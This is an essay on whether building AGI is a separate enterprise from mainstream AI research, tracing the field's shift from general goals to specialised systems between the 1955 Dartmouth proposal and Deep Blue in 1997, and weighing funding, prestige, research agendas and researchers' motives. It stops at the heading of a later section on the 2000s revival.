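# Whether building AGI is a separate enterprise from AI research, and how researchers' motives differ

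## What it would mean for AGI work to be a separate enterprise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can perform or learn tasks across most domains as a human can. People disagree about what the term means and whether any existing system qualifies. The researchers who met at the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop, usually considered the start of AI research, already hoped for machines with the broad abilities of a person. Over the next few decades, most of their successors turned to specialised systems, each for one kind of problem. In the early 2000s, a small group revived the general aim and named it AGI. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind now say they are trying to build it.

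It isn't obvious how people trying to build AGI relate to the rest of AI research. Someone who improves software for reading X-rays and someone who wants to build a machine that can do any intellectual job may both call themselves AI researchers and work with neural networks. They could be working in two branches of the same field, or doing different things for different reasons.

### Four terms

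Narrow AI is built for one task or one family of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only played chess, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins. "Narrow" describes a system's breadth, not its skill. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies systems by both breadth and performance. It puts AlphaFold at the top level for performance, above every human, and Deep Blue one level lower, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

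Human-level AI is the older name for AI that matches human abilities. There is no agreed example of it, so any definition has to state what would count. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), defined it as the ability to do the tasks for which people get paid. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) instead divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. The two measures can give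 different results for the same machine, since a program might do paid work as a coder and still be poor at learning anything new.

Burnell and colleagues use "AGI" where an earlier generation would have used "human-level AI", and many authors treat the terms as synonyms. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), those who prefer "AGI" tend to emphasize generality, meaning the ability to transfer knowledge from one setting to another. Definitions otherwise vary, and Goldfeder and colleagues sort them by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, important tasks, tasks humans can do, or the important tasks among those humans can do. OpenAI's charter refers to doing tasks, specifically outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", while the roboticist Murray Shanahan defines AGI as a system that can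 learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can.

What counts as AGI depends on whose definition is used. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 57 out of 100, including zero for storing new long-term memories. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed the public to the era of AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The same day ARC Prize, the foundation behind a reasoning test on which Astra had just set the record, wrote that it was not claiming the model was AGI. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) attributes such disagreements to different meanings of the term. Some people mean a system that does well-specified tasks while a person watches, and others mean one that an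 employer could trust to work unsupervised. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which grew out of the AGI revival of the 2000s, points out that Brockman gave no definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability in almost every domain, and it remains hypothetical. Morris and colleagues define it as a system that outperforms all humans across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists many definitions, one of which uses "AI+" for any machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Such a machine could be only slightly more intelligent, and so not a superintelligence. Official usage has recently made the word less clear. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to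 say "superintelligence" where they had said "artificial intelligence". As Infobae notes, the order for now keeps the meaning that existing law gives to AI. That meaning covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, which would seem to include spam filters.

### What "general" can mean

In an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas distinguishes generality from intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them almost anything. Generality can also be treated as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts the two columns of Morris and colleagues, "narrow" and "general",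 with a proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who grade agents on five levels by the number and variety of tasks they master. If Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are right, AGI work may differ from other AI work only in degree.

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction that he still revises, Pei Wang distinguishes four meanings of the "G". Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, helped found the AGI community, the researchers around the 2006 AGI workshop and the conferences and journal that followed.

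The crudest meaning is that the system can solve all problems. Wang reports that critics attack this idea but that no AGI researcher has proposed it.

A far more common idea is that a general system can solve every problem humans can solve. On this view, large language models look like the right approach. Wang notes the objection that the idea ties intelligence to one species and to outward behaviour. Alan Turing had already suggested that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does.

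A third meaning comes from mathematics, where a general system could solve every computable problem, meaning every problem that some program could solve in principle. AIXI, a formal model of an ideal agent, is general in this sense. It combines a theory of predicting from any sequence of observations with a theory of choosing the action with the best expected result. AIXI is defined exactly, but nobody can build it because it is uncomputable.

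Finally, a system may be general in the sense that it can try any problem it can represent, without a guarantee of success. Wang's example is NARS, a reasoning program he designed to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. Critics call this meaning vague and add that such a system need not behave like a person.

Who counts as working on AGI depends on these distinctions. A company that trains ever larger language models is doing central AGI work if "general" means "whatever humans can do", but it is doing something else by the standard Wang applies to NARS. He complains that many people now equate AGI with language models.

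Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, also attack the human standard more radically, arguing that humans are not general in the first place. They say Magnus Carlsen looks good at chess only beside other people, since an ordinary computer can beat him. In their view, evolution made us good at the tasks our survival required, and we do not notice the tasks we are bad at. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that they confuse general with universal intelligence, and that the brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

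The two sides largely agree on what people can do, but disagree on whether a capacity counts when no one could live long enough to use it. Hassabis's position is close to that of Wang and the AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2007 that a general system has the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience".

### Three answers

Many in the AGI community hold that AGI is the original AI under a new name. According to Wang, they added the "G" to distinguish their work from the problem-specific research that had taken over the name "AI". *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) also describes a return to the founders' vision.

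Others say the label "AGI" serves fundraising. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls it little more than "a very good marketing slogan". In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that making promises too vague and distant to check keeps investors' money and attention coming.

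Another view is that AGI research did split from the rest of the field, but that general-purpose models, single models that people use for many tasks, have since brought the two back together. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) still placed AGI research outside the mainstream. Agüera y Arcas now says that AI became general once it had language, which would make the mainstream's own models general.

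### The four tests

An enterprise here means more than a topic: it has funders, a way of earning respect, a set of problems and a story about its purpose. Each of these offers a way to test whether a group that says it is building AGI is a separate enterprise.

| Test | Result that counts for a separate enterprise | Result that counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Funding: who pays | The money comes from people who want general AI in particular and would not pay for other AI research | The same agencies, companies and customers pay for both |
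| Prestige: what earns esteem | Work that makes a name among AGI researchers does little for a career elsewhere in AI, or harms it | Both groups admire the same results and publish them in the same places |
| Research agenda: what gets worked on | AGI groups choose problems and designs that other AI researchers would not | The daily work would look the same without the word "AGI" in the plan |
| Self-understanding: what people say they are doing | AGI researchers describe a different kind of activity, and outsiders agree | They describe ordinary AI research, perhaps with a longer horizon |

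The tests can give conflicting results. For example, two groups might train the same kind of neural network with the same methods, one on a public grant and the other on venture capital. The difference in funding alone is weak evidence that their enterprises are separate, since university and industrial chemists also have different funders and both do chemistry. It is stronger evidence when the funder's terms affect the work itself, for example by determining what stays secret or what counts as finished.

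Researchers' recollections differ on which side looked down on the other. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building thinking machines got a reputation as "a nutcase". Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI in those years, remembers the slight coming from the other side. She told Scientific American that "AGI" was a pejorative that divided researchers into those who did meaningful work and those who supposedly did not. Both have a stake in the dispute. The AGI community's conference (since 2008) and journal (since 2009) are firmer evidence of a separate enterprise, though many ordinary subfields have those too.

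The research agenda deserves the most weight because it concerns the work itself, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Wang, who works on AGI himself, maintains that AGI projects share many techniques with mainstream AI but that building a general-purpose system forces very different design decisions. A specialised product can also be one step in a plan to build a general system. Bryson points out that narrow goals such as game-playing later helped to advance machine intelligence, so a list of what a group has built may not reveal its aims.

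Whether researchers see AGI work as separate from AI research depends on which period of AI research they have in mind. A researcher who in 2006 saw AGI as the original AI was claiming to be separate from the field as it was that year, but part of the field as it was in 1956.

The tests can give different results, so which ones are met matters more than how many. A group with its own investors and rhetoric but the same agenda as everyone else would fit the fundraising answer. Agendas that differed around 2007 but had merged by the 2020s would fit the account of a split that later ended.

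### Stated and revealed motives

Two groups could do identical work for different reasons, so identifying their motives takes evidence beyond the work itself. A motive can be stated, meaning that a person or organisation gives it as the reason for their work, or revealed, meaning that an observer infers it from conduct such as taking a job, signing a contract or giving up shares.

Stated motives are hard to interpret because they are addressed to an audience. Sociologists of technology have long observed that promises about a technology help to bring in the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise likelier to come true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies this to essays by people at the front of AGI development, and argues that their technical claims serve partly to make a larger vision credible. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that venture capitalists can present extreme risk-taking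 as an ethical duty when the stated aim is to safeguard humanity's future. These public statements and documents can show that a noble reason is useful to the person who gives it, but not that the reason is false, because people often believe what it suits them to believe.

What researchers do is harder to fake than what they say, but easier to misread. A researcher might leave a university for a frontier laboratory, one of the companies that train the most capable general models, because of the salary, the computing power, the colleagues, a conviction that AGI will cure diseases, or a fear that someone less careful will build it first. An act that requires a sacrifice, such as resigning before valuable shares are theirs to keep, leaves fewer possible explanations than one that benefits the person. Even then, an outsider rarely knows what other offers the person had.

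An organisation's motives are even harder to establish, because a contract records what several parties could agree on, and each may have signed for its own reason. The best evidence of motive is probably a private statement, or one made before the person had anything to gain from it, compared with what that person later did.

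## How AI research moved from a general goal to specialised systems, 1955 to 1997

On 31 August 1955 John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer's work on "artificial intelligence", a phrase McCarthy had coined for the occasion. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

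"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) lists seven topics: how to write programs that use a computer's full capacity, how a computer could use language, how artificial neurons could form concepts, a theory of how much calculation a problem requires, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thought. None of these was a product or a job that a customer would have paid for. The applicants thought that ten well-chosen people could make a significant advance on at least one of the problems in two months.

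The Rockefeller Foundation was less sure. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy asked for $13,500 for two months and got $7,500 for five weeks. Robert Morison, who ran the foundation's biological and medical research, wrote to him that the new field was still hard to grasp and justified only "a modest gamble". IBM, Bell Laboratories and RAND, a research corporation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, supported their own researchers who attended.

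McCarthy opened his recollections, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), by saying that he would explain how far the meeting was the start of AI, since ideas about thinking machines were much older. But the meeting gave the field its name and a written statement of its aim, which was general.

### Why the founders wanted thinking machines

The founders of AI had different reasons for pursuing the same goal. Minsky mainly wanted to build machines. Before Dartmouth he had built one that simulated learning with a network of artificial neurons, and he later defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. That definition doesn't require machines to do these things the way people do.

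McCarthy wanted to write down common sense in a formal language. In a 1958 paper he proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would store everyday facts as sentences of logic and deduce from them what to do. His example was a man at his desk who has to get to the airport. Given that the car is at home and that people can walk to cars and drive them, the program should deduce that he ought to walk to the car and drive. A person could improve the program by telling it something new instead of rewriting it.

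Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked at RAND and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, wanted to explain human thought. They added four pages to the Dartmouth plans in March 1956. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that they described their subject as complex information processing, much of which came under the heading of artificial intelligence. They asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems and compared the transcripts line by line with the steps their program took, which would have been of little use if they had only wanted a powerful program.

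Rochester had both kinds of motive. In the short biography attached to the proposal, he said he was interested in getting machines to do things that only people could do before, and in using computers to test theories about the nervous system.

At first these differences mattered little, because each reason seemed to call for a general machine. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010) quotes McCarthy's view that imitating the human intellect and writing programs that simply behave intelligently were competitors in a race, and that each should eventually succeed. Once general machines proved hard to build, the different reasons led to different kinds of work. A psychologist can learn a lot from a program that imitates one kind of reasoning, and a logician can formalise common sense for years without a working program. An engineer who wants useful machines can be satisfied with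 one that does a single task.

### How general the early programs were

The General Problem Solver, which Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw began in 1957, has the best claim to generality of any early program. It worked by a method they called means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the current state with the goal. If they match, stop.
2. If they don't, pick the most important difference between them.
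3. Look up, in a table, an operator (a permitted move) that reduces that kind of difference.
4. Check whether the operator fits the current state. If it doesn't, make "change the state so that the operator fits" a smaller goal, and work on that goal from step 1.
5. Apply the operator, treat the result as the current state, and return to step 1.

If a line of attack led nowhere, the program dropped it and tried another operator.

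One of its logic problems was to turn the formula R ∧ (¬P → Q), "R, and if not P then Q", into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, "Q or P, and R". The program compared the two and found R on the wrong side, so it applied a rule from its table for swapping the two sides of an "and". This gave (¬P → Q) ∧ R. The left-hand parts still differed, because one had an "if-then" where the other had an "or". Another rule rewrites "if A then B" as "not A, or B". Since "not not P" is just P, this gave (P ∨ Q) ∧ R. Swapping P and Q then produced the goal.

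The designers called the program general because none of its five steps refers to logic. By 1969 Newell and his student George Ernst had run versions of it on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, simple integration in calculus and parsing English sentences. But for each task a person first had to choose how to represent the states, write down the operators, name and rank the relevant differences, and fill in the table. This work is much of what people ordinarily mean by understanding a problem. The program was general in the weakest sense that Wang distinguishes, since it could try any problem that someone had already put into its terms.

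Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he developed at IBM in the 1950s, looks like the opposite. It played one game. It looked several moves ahead and scored each position it reached with a weighted sum,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f is a feature of the board, such as an advantage in pieces, and each w is the importance the program gives it. The program then compared its immediate score for the current board with the score it got by looking ahead. If they disagreed, it adjusted the weights so that its first impression would be closer to the more careful judgment next time. Samuel reported in 1959 that eight to ten hours of play were enough for the program to become a better player than he was.

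Research with a general aim could produce a program with only one skill. Arthur Samuel chose checkers because its simple rules let him concentrate on learning, and he expected the principles to apply well beyond the game, as they did. Brooks traces reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to early game-playing work. The method was later central to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.

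DENDRAL is harder to fit into that pattern. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist and former doctoral student of Simon's, started it at Stanford in 1965 with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and the chemist Carl Djerassi soon joined them. The program worked out the structure of an organic molecule from its chemical formula and its mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments produced when an instrument breaks the molecule apart. It first used chemists' rules to infer which groups of atoms the molecule must or can't contain. Then it generated the structures that met those constraints, predicted each one's spectrum, and ranked them by how well the predictions matched the real spectrum.

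Feigenbaum concluded that the program's performance depended far more on the chemical knowledge in it than on its method of reasoning. This was a scientific argument for specialisation. If competence comes mainly from knowledge, and chemists' knowledge is of little use to geologists, then a competent program is best built by picking one subject and interviewing its experts. He reached this conclusion without outside pressure, while funding was still easy to get.

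Much of the other early work fell between general and specialised research. Researchers wrote programs for a "blocks world", a simulated table with a few toy blocks on it, in which a program could plan how to stack the blocks or answer questions about them in English. Brooks, who has spent his career in the field, writes that researchers chose blocks because computers were tiny and cameras hard to connect, and because they thought they could make progress there on problems that mattered for human-level intelligence, rather than out of interest in blocks themselves. I see no reason to doubt him about the motive. But success with blocks was a poor guide to success elsewhere, because a programmer can list every relevant fact about a world with a dozen objects, and nobody can do that for a kitchen.

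### Open-ended money, and the end of it

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US defence department, became the main funder of AI research in the early 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who ran its computing office from 1962, preferred to fund able researchers and let them choose their problems. In 1963 ARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about $2.2 million for a computing project that included Minsky's AI group, and it continued to pay roughly $3 million a year into the 1970s. It also funded McCarthy's new laboratory at Stanford and Newell and Simon's group at Carnegie. The AI historian Rebecca Skinner calls the 1960s the field's belle époque in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2013).

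For about a decade, researchers here had both a general goal and generous funding. When McCarthy argued for continued support from the defence agency, he still described the ultimate goal of AI as programs with all the intellectual abilities of humans.

In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield attached a clause to the military procurement act for the 1970 fiscal year that barred the defence department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". A year later Congress loosened the wording to allow research that, in the defence secretary's opinion, had a potential relationship to a military function. The habit of asking for military relevance outlasted the clause. ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972, becoming DARPA, and George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, expected applicants to explain what they were trying to do, what it would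 cost, and what mid-term and final "exams" would show whether they had succeeded.

Nils Nilsson's own career shows the effect. He helped to build Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed with ARPA's money from 1966 to 1972. The project tried to combine vision, planning and action in one machine, and Shakey could plan a route through several rooms and push boxes to where someone wanted them. Nilsson titled the end of his account "Shakey Runs into Funding Troubles". The group moved on to a computer-based consultant, which was still ambitious and drew on the same research, but was meant for the specific task of talking a mechanic through a repair.

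ARPA funded speech research on the new terms. In 1971 it began a five-year programme, at about $3 million a year, to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and get fewer than 10 per cent of sentences wrong. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met this target in 1976, but DARPA declined to pay for a follow-up. Each team had used its own vocabulary, grammar and speakers, so it was difficult to tell how much of Harpy's success came from an easier task.

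In Britain the pressure came from a single reviewer, the applied mathematician James Lighthill. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked him to assess the field and published his report in 1973. *Part I Artificial Intelligence* divided AI into category A, advanced automation, which replaces people with machines for specific purposes; category C, computer studies of the brain; and category B, a bridge between them, which in practice meant building robots. Lighthill accepted that A and C had a future as parts of engineering and biology respectively. He found category B even more disappointing, both in its results and in "the establishment of good reasons for doing such work", and concluded that it gave no grounds for a unified discipline.

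Lighthill was asking the same question about AI as a whole that people now ask about AGI. He thought the specialised work was real but the general enterprise meant to unite it was empty. McCarthy and Donald Michie of Edinburgh argued against him in a televised debate that year. McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out what AI researchers considered their subject, the study of intelligence itself, apart from any brain or application. The council sided with Lighthill and cut back its support at most universities.

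His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has b choices at each step and must look d steps ahead faces about bᵈ possibilities. With 35 choices, roughly the average number of legal moves in a chess position, ten steps give 35¹⁰, or nearly three million billion. Methods that work in a world of ten blocks therefore fail in a larger one, even on much faster computers. McCarthy and colleagues had seen the problem in 1955. The fourth topic in their proposal noted that a well-defined problem can be solved by trying every answer in order, but that this is inefficient. They underestimated how much of the difficulty of AI came from this problem.

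Open Philanthropy (2016), a foundation that reviewed the history of AI forecasts, places the peak of excitement between 1956 and 1973. In 1957, Simon said that machines would, in a visible future, handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. By 1973, neither funders nor most researchers were making such predictions. The foundation found that after that, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of earlier optimism.

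### Expert systems and Strategic Computing

Meanwhile, narrow programs had started to make money. The Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers as sets of parts, and sales staff often sent in orders that lacked a cable or a power supply, or listed components that didn't fit together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote a program, first called R1 and later XCON, that checked each order, added what was missing and planned where the parts would go in their cabinets. Digital began using it in 1980. By the mid-1980s, estimates of its savings ranged from $25 million to $40 million a year.

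XCON consisted of if-then rules, such as "if the order has this device and no free slot of the right type, add a cabinet." Newell and Simon had used such rules, which they called productions, to model how people solve problems, and programmers at Carnegie had turned them into a programming language. A method for modelling human thought thus became the basis for a program that did one clerical job. Because Digital kept bringing out new hardware, the rules grew from fewer than 800 to several thousand, and engineers had to revise a large share of them every year.

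Companies rushed to build similar "expert systems". Open Philanthropy points out that the second wave of excitement about AI, in the early 1980s, was about these products and hardly at all about human-level machines. Researchers seeking investors could talk about machines that think in 1957, but in 1983 they did better to talk about saving clients money.

Governments also returned to funding AI. In 1982 Japan started its Fifth Generation project, a plan for computers built around logical reasoning. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, worth £350 million over five years, which reversed much of the retreat from AI research that had followed Lighthill's report. DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year and planned to spend $600 million in the first five years. It had spent about $1 billion by the programme's end in 1993.

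Strategic Computing is hard to classify as funding for either general or specialised AI. Its planners wanted machines that could see, understand speech, and reason, and they funded work on all of these abilities as a common base of technology. Congress wanted weapons, so the base had to serve three military projects: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Teams made useful progress on the components, but nobody combined them into anything like a general reasoning machine, and the planners gradually stopped expecting one.

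In 1987 the mathematician Jack Schwartz took over the DARPA office that funded AI research and cut its spending on AI, which he thought had produced clever programs and few principles. He still took the general goal seriously, and Nilsson quotes him writing that same year that if people can create artificial intelligences at all, superintelligences might swiftly follow. Around the same time, many companies found their expert systems costly to maintain, and the makers of specialised AI computers lost their market to cheaper machines.

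Researchers adjusted to this "AI winter" by promising less. According to Nilsson, agencies and companies now looked to computing in general to solve their problems. They used AI methods where these helped, as components of databases, user interfaces and games. He writes that AI researchers began to be satisfied with "adding bits of intelligence here and there".

### One task, one score

In the second half of the 1980s, DARPA returned to speech and language research with a different way of managing it, the shared-task evaluation, in which every team works on the same problem and an outside body scores them all. The sponsor collected data, for instance recordings of people asking questions about naval ships, and gave each team the same portion for building its system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, held back another portion. On a set date the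 teams ran their systems on the hidden recordings and sent in the output, and the institute scored it with one formula. The teams then met to compare methods, and some months later they repeated the process.

For speech the formula was the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it missed, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the speaker actually said. If someone says "show me flights from Boston to Denver" and the system writes "show me flight from Boston Denver", it has one substitution and one deletion in seven words, an error rate of 29 per cent.

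Earlier teams had demonstrated their systems on examples they chose themselves, so a sponsor couldn't tell whether the underlying method was good. Common data and a hidden test made overselling difficult and small improvements visible, and they let teams adopt whatever had worked for their rivals. Error rates fell year after year. Similar contests began in 1987 for extracting facts from naval messages and in 1992 for searching large collections of text.

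DARPA's speech recognition evaluations favoured narrow work. Teams moved up the ranking by transcribing questions about ships more accurately, and building a system that could learn a new subject from scratch didn't help unless it also transcribed better. Word error rate counted every wrong word equally, so writing "Austin" for "Boston" was scored the same as writing "a" for "the", though only the first error changes a traveller's destination. Statistical methods, which estimated from recordings how likely each sound and sequence of words was, did well on this measure without trying to represent what the speaker wanted. In the early 1990s DARPA added a task that scored the answers a system retrieved from a flight database, which came closer to testing understanding, but only of air travel.

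General ability had no equivalent score, so a proposal to work on it couldn't promise measurable improvement. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had co-founded an expert-system company, expressed the prevailing attitude when he wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (1997) that a field should be able to demonstrate incremental progress. He thought many researchers and many of their funders shared that view.

Cohen and Howe (1988) proposed another way to evaluate research in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*. They recommended different criteria for each of five stages of a project, so that researchers would learn how and why a method worked. A contest can show a sponsor that one system beat another, and by how much, without anyone knowing why, but it was much easier to run a programme on contests.

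Researchers also came to earn recognition within specialised fields, so a vision researcher could have a distinguished career by impressing other vision researchers. Brooks recalls that as researchers found a common set of problems, they would set up their own conferences and journals, with reviewers who knew the history of those problems. He counts at least twenty or thirty such groups, and in 1987 he helped to found a computer vision journal.

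The Turing Award, computing's highest honour, went to Minsky in 1969, McCarthy in 1971, and Newell and Simon in 1975, whose citation mentions the psychology of human cognition. The next award for AI, in 1994, went to Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy, who had led Carnegie Mellon's speech work, for large systems that demonstrated the "practical importance and potential commercial impact" of the technology. What the committee praised had clearly changed, though a handful of prizes is thin evidence and prizes lag behind the work by decades.

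### Why researchers gave up the general aim

In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) wrote that the field's main goal was at first to build programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, and that the emphasis later shifted to "performance programs", which were highly competent in one limited area. Nilsson had worked on both kinds, first on the robot Shakey and then on PROSPECTOR, an expert system he helped develop that advised geologists on where to look for ore.

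He explained the shift more fully in the abstract of a later talk, *Routes to the Summit*, which compares human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain. The lower slopes were easy and the climbers became overconfident, until critics pointed out that all the successes had come on limited terrain. Some climbers gave up on the summit and said it was nobler to use their equipment to help people lower down. The rest went back to improve their equipment, and the new methods were so useful that more of them left to work on problems in biology, business and defence. In this version, researchers leave because the climb is hard and there is good work to do elsewhere, and funders hardly appear.

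Brooks disagrees that AI researchers ever abandoned the general goal. He says general intelligence was always their aim, even when their results looked narrow and their applications were narrower. Each man's account suits his purpose. Brooks wrote to deflate the claims of newer groups that call their work AGI, and his case is stronger if other AI researchers had been pursuing the same goal all along. Nilsson wanted to persuade colleagues to return to the original aim, and that appeal is stronger if they had abandoned it.

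I suspect Brooks is describing what researchers hoped for and Nilsson what they did from day to day. Feigenbaum shows that the two can differ. He built the program that did most to make specialisation respectable, but in 2003 he still called computational intelligence the "manifest destiny" of computer science. Daily work counts for more in deciding whether there were separate enterprises, because an ultimate hope that doesn't affect which problems a person picks, or whom they try to impress, doesn't distinguish them from a colleague without it.

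Some researchers still worked directly toward the general goal. Newell spent his last years on Soar, a single architecture meant to account for all of human cognition. Douglas Lenat, then a professor at Stanford, started the largest such effort, Cyc, in 1984. He thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked the ordinary knowledge everyone has. His example was a medical program that might diagnose measles when given a description of a rusty old car.

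Lenat's remedy was to write the ordinary knowledge down. Someone who reads "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was greatly saddened." infers, without noticing, that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. Lenat's staff looked for such gaps in encyclopedia articles and filled them in by hand, in a logical language, with rules such as "if A causes B, then A comes before B". Once Cyc had enough of this knowledge to follow an encyclopedia, it was supposed to read and learn on its own, and eventually to run experiments that would yield knowledge nobody had.

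The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium of American companies formed in response to the Japanese project, funded Cyc for about ten years, until Lenat founded his own company, Cycorp, in 1994. The consortium's head, the retired admiral Bobby Ray Inman, had persuaded Lenat to leave Stanford to join it. Lenat first believed that Cyc would need a couple of million general assertions. By the time Nilsson wrote his history, Lenat's estimate was about 200 million.

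The shift is usually explained by pressure from funders or by the difficulty of the problem. Cyc suggests that pressure was not the main cause. If it were, a project with a patient sponsor and an openly general goal should have got noticeably further than the rest. Lenat's project had both for a decade, yet his estimate of the remaining work grew a hundredfold. In the 1960s, ARPA made few demands on the researchers it funded, and their programs still worked only in small, tidy domains. DENDRAL, a specialised system, also began four years before the Mansfield Amendment restricted military research funding.

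Funders strongly influenced what happened next by deciding which laboratories closed, as in Britain, and which research received money. They steered Shakey's builders towards work on a repair assistant, and through shared tasks they created a system in which a young researcher could publish steadily on a narrow problem but hardly at all on a general one. Some neglected approach might have worked with more support. Neural networks, one of the original Dartmouth topics, received little money for much of the 1970s, yet they underlie today's general-purpose models. But those models also depend on computing power and quantities of text that nobody had in 1975 or even 1995, so larger grants probably would not have produced them much sooner.

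Difficulty seems to me the better explanation of why the general programs stalled, and the funders' terms the better explanation of why so few people kept trying. The two are connected, since Lighthill and Schwartz withdrew money largely because they judged that the work was stuck. The specialised work was also attractive in itself, which Nilsson treats as the central reason. Even without a threat from Congress, researchers who could help a chemist identify a molecule that year had reason to prefer such work to a general goal they might never reach.

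Nilsson ended his 1995 article by predicting that the field would soon return to pursuing general, humanlike competence, and that general programs would use performance programs as tools, much as people do. A small group did revive the aim in the following decade, mostly outside the leading AI departments.

### Deep Blue

Specialised AI had its best-known victory two years after Nilsson's article, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in New York. The six-game match ended on 11 May 1997 with a score of 3½ to 2½. Simon and Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

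The founders had cared about chess because they thought it required thought. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in the 1950s that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue succeeded by a different method, examining around 200 million positions a second on 480 chips that Feng-hsiung Hsu had designed only for chess. Hsu had begun the project as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon.

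Speed alone wouldn't have been enough, because checking all 35¹⁰ sequences of ten moves at 200 million positions a second would take about 160 days. But a program can ignore any line of play once it has found a reply that makes it worse than a line already examined. If it looks at the best moves first, this cuts the number of positions to around 100 million, which takes half a second to check. Engineers could make the search manageable with pruning and special hardware because chess has a small board, exact rules and an unambiguous result. Grandmasters helped them tune the thousands of features by which the machine judged a position, but none of this would have helped it play checkers.

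IBM paid for Deep Blue out of its own budget, with no agency pushing it towards a narrow system. It got enormous publicity and retired the machine after the match. Three days after the final game, Robin Hanson, who later became an economist at George Mason University, wrote in a mailing-list message, *Is Software Generality Overrated?* (1997), that a focused, non-general system had once again passed a long-foreseen milestone through fairly standard software engineering. He didn't doubt that someone would eventually write software as general as a human, but he asked how long the costs of generality would delay it, given that people are already general and often can't use much of their generality at work.

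McCarthy had long compared chess to the fruit fly, the simple organism geneticists used to work out the laws of heredity. After the match he complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing.

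## The researchers who revived the general goal under the name AGI, 2001 to 2012

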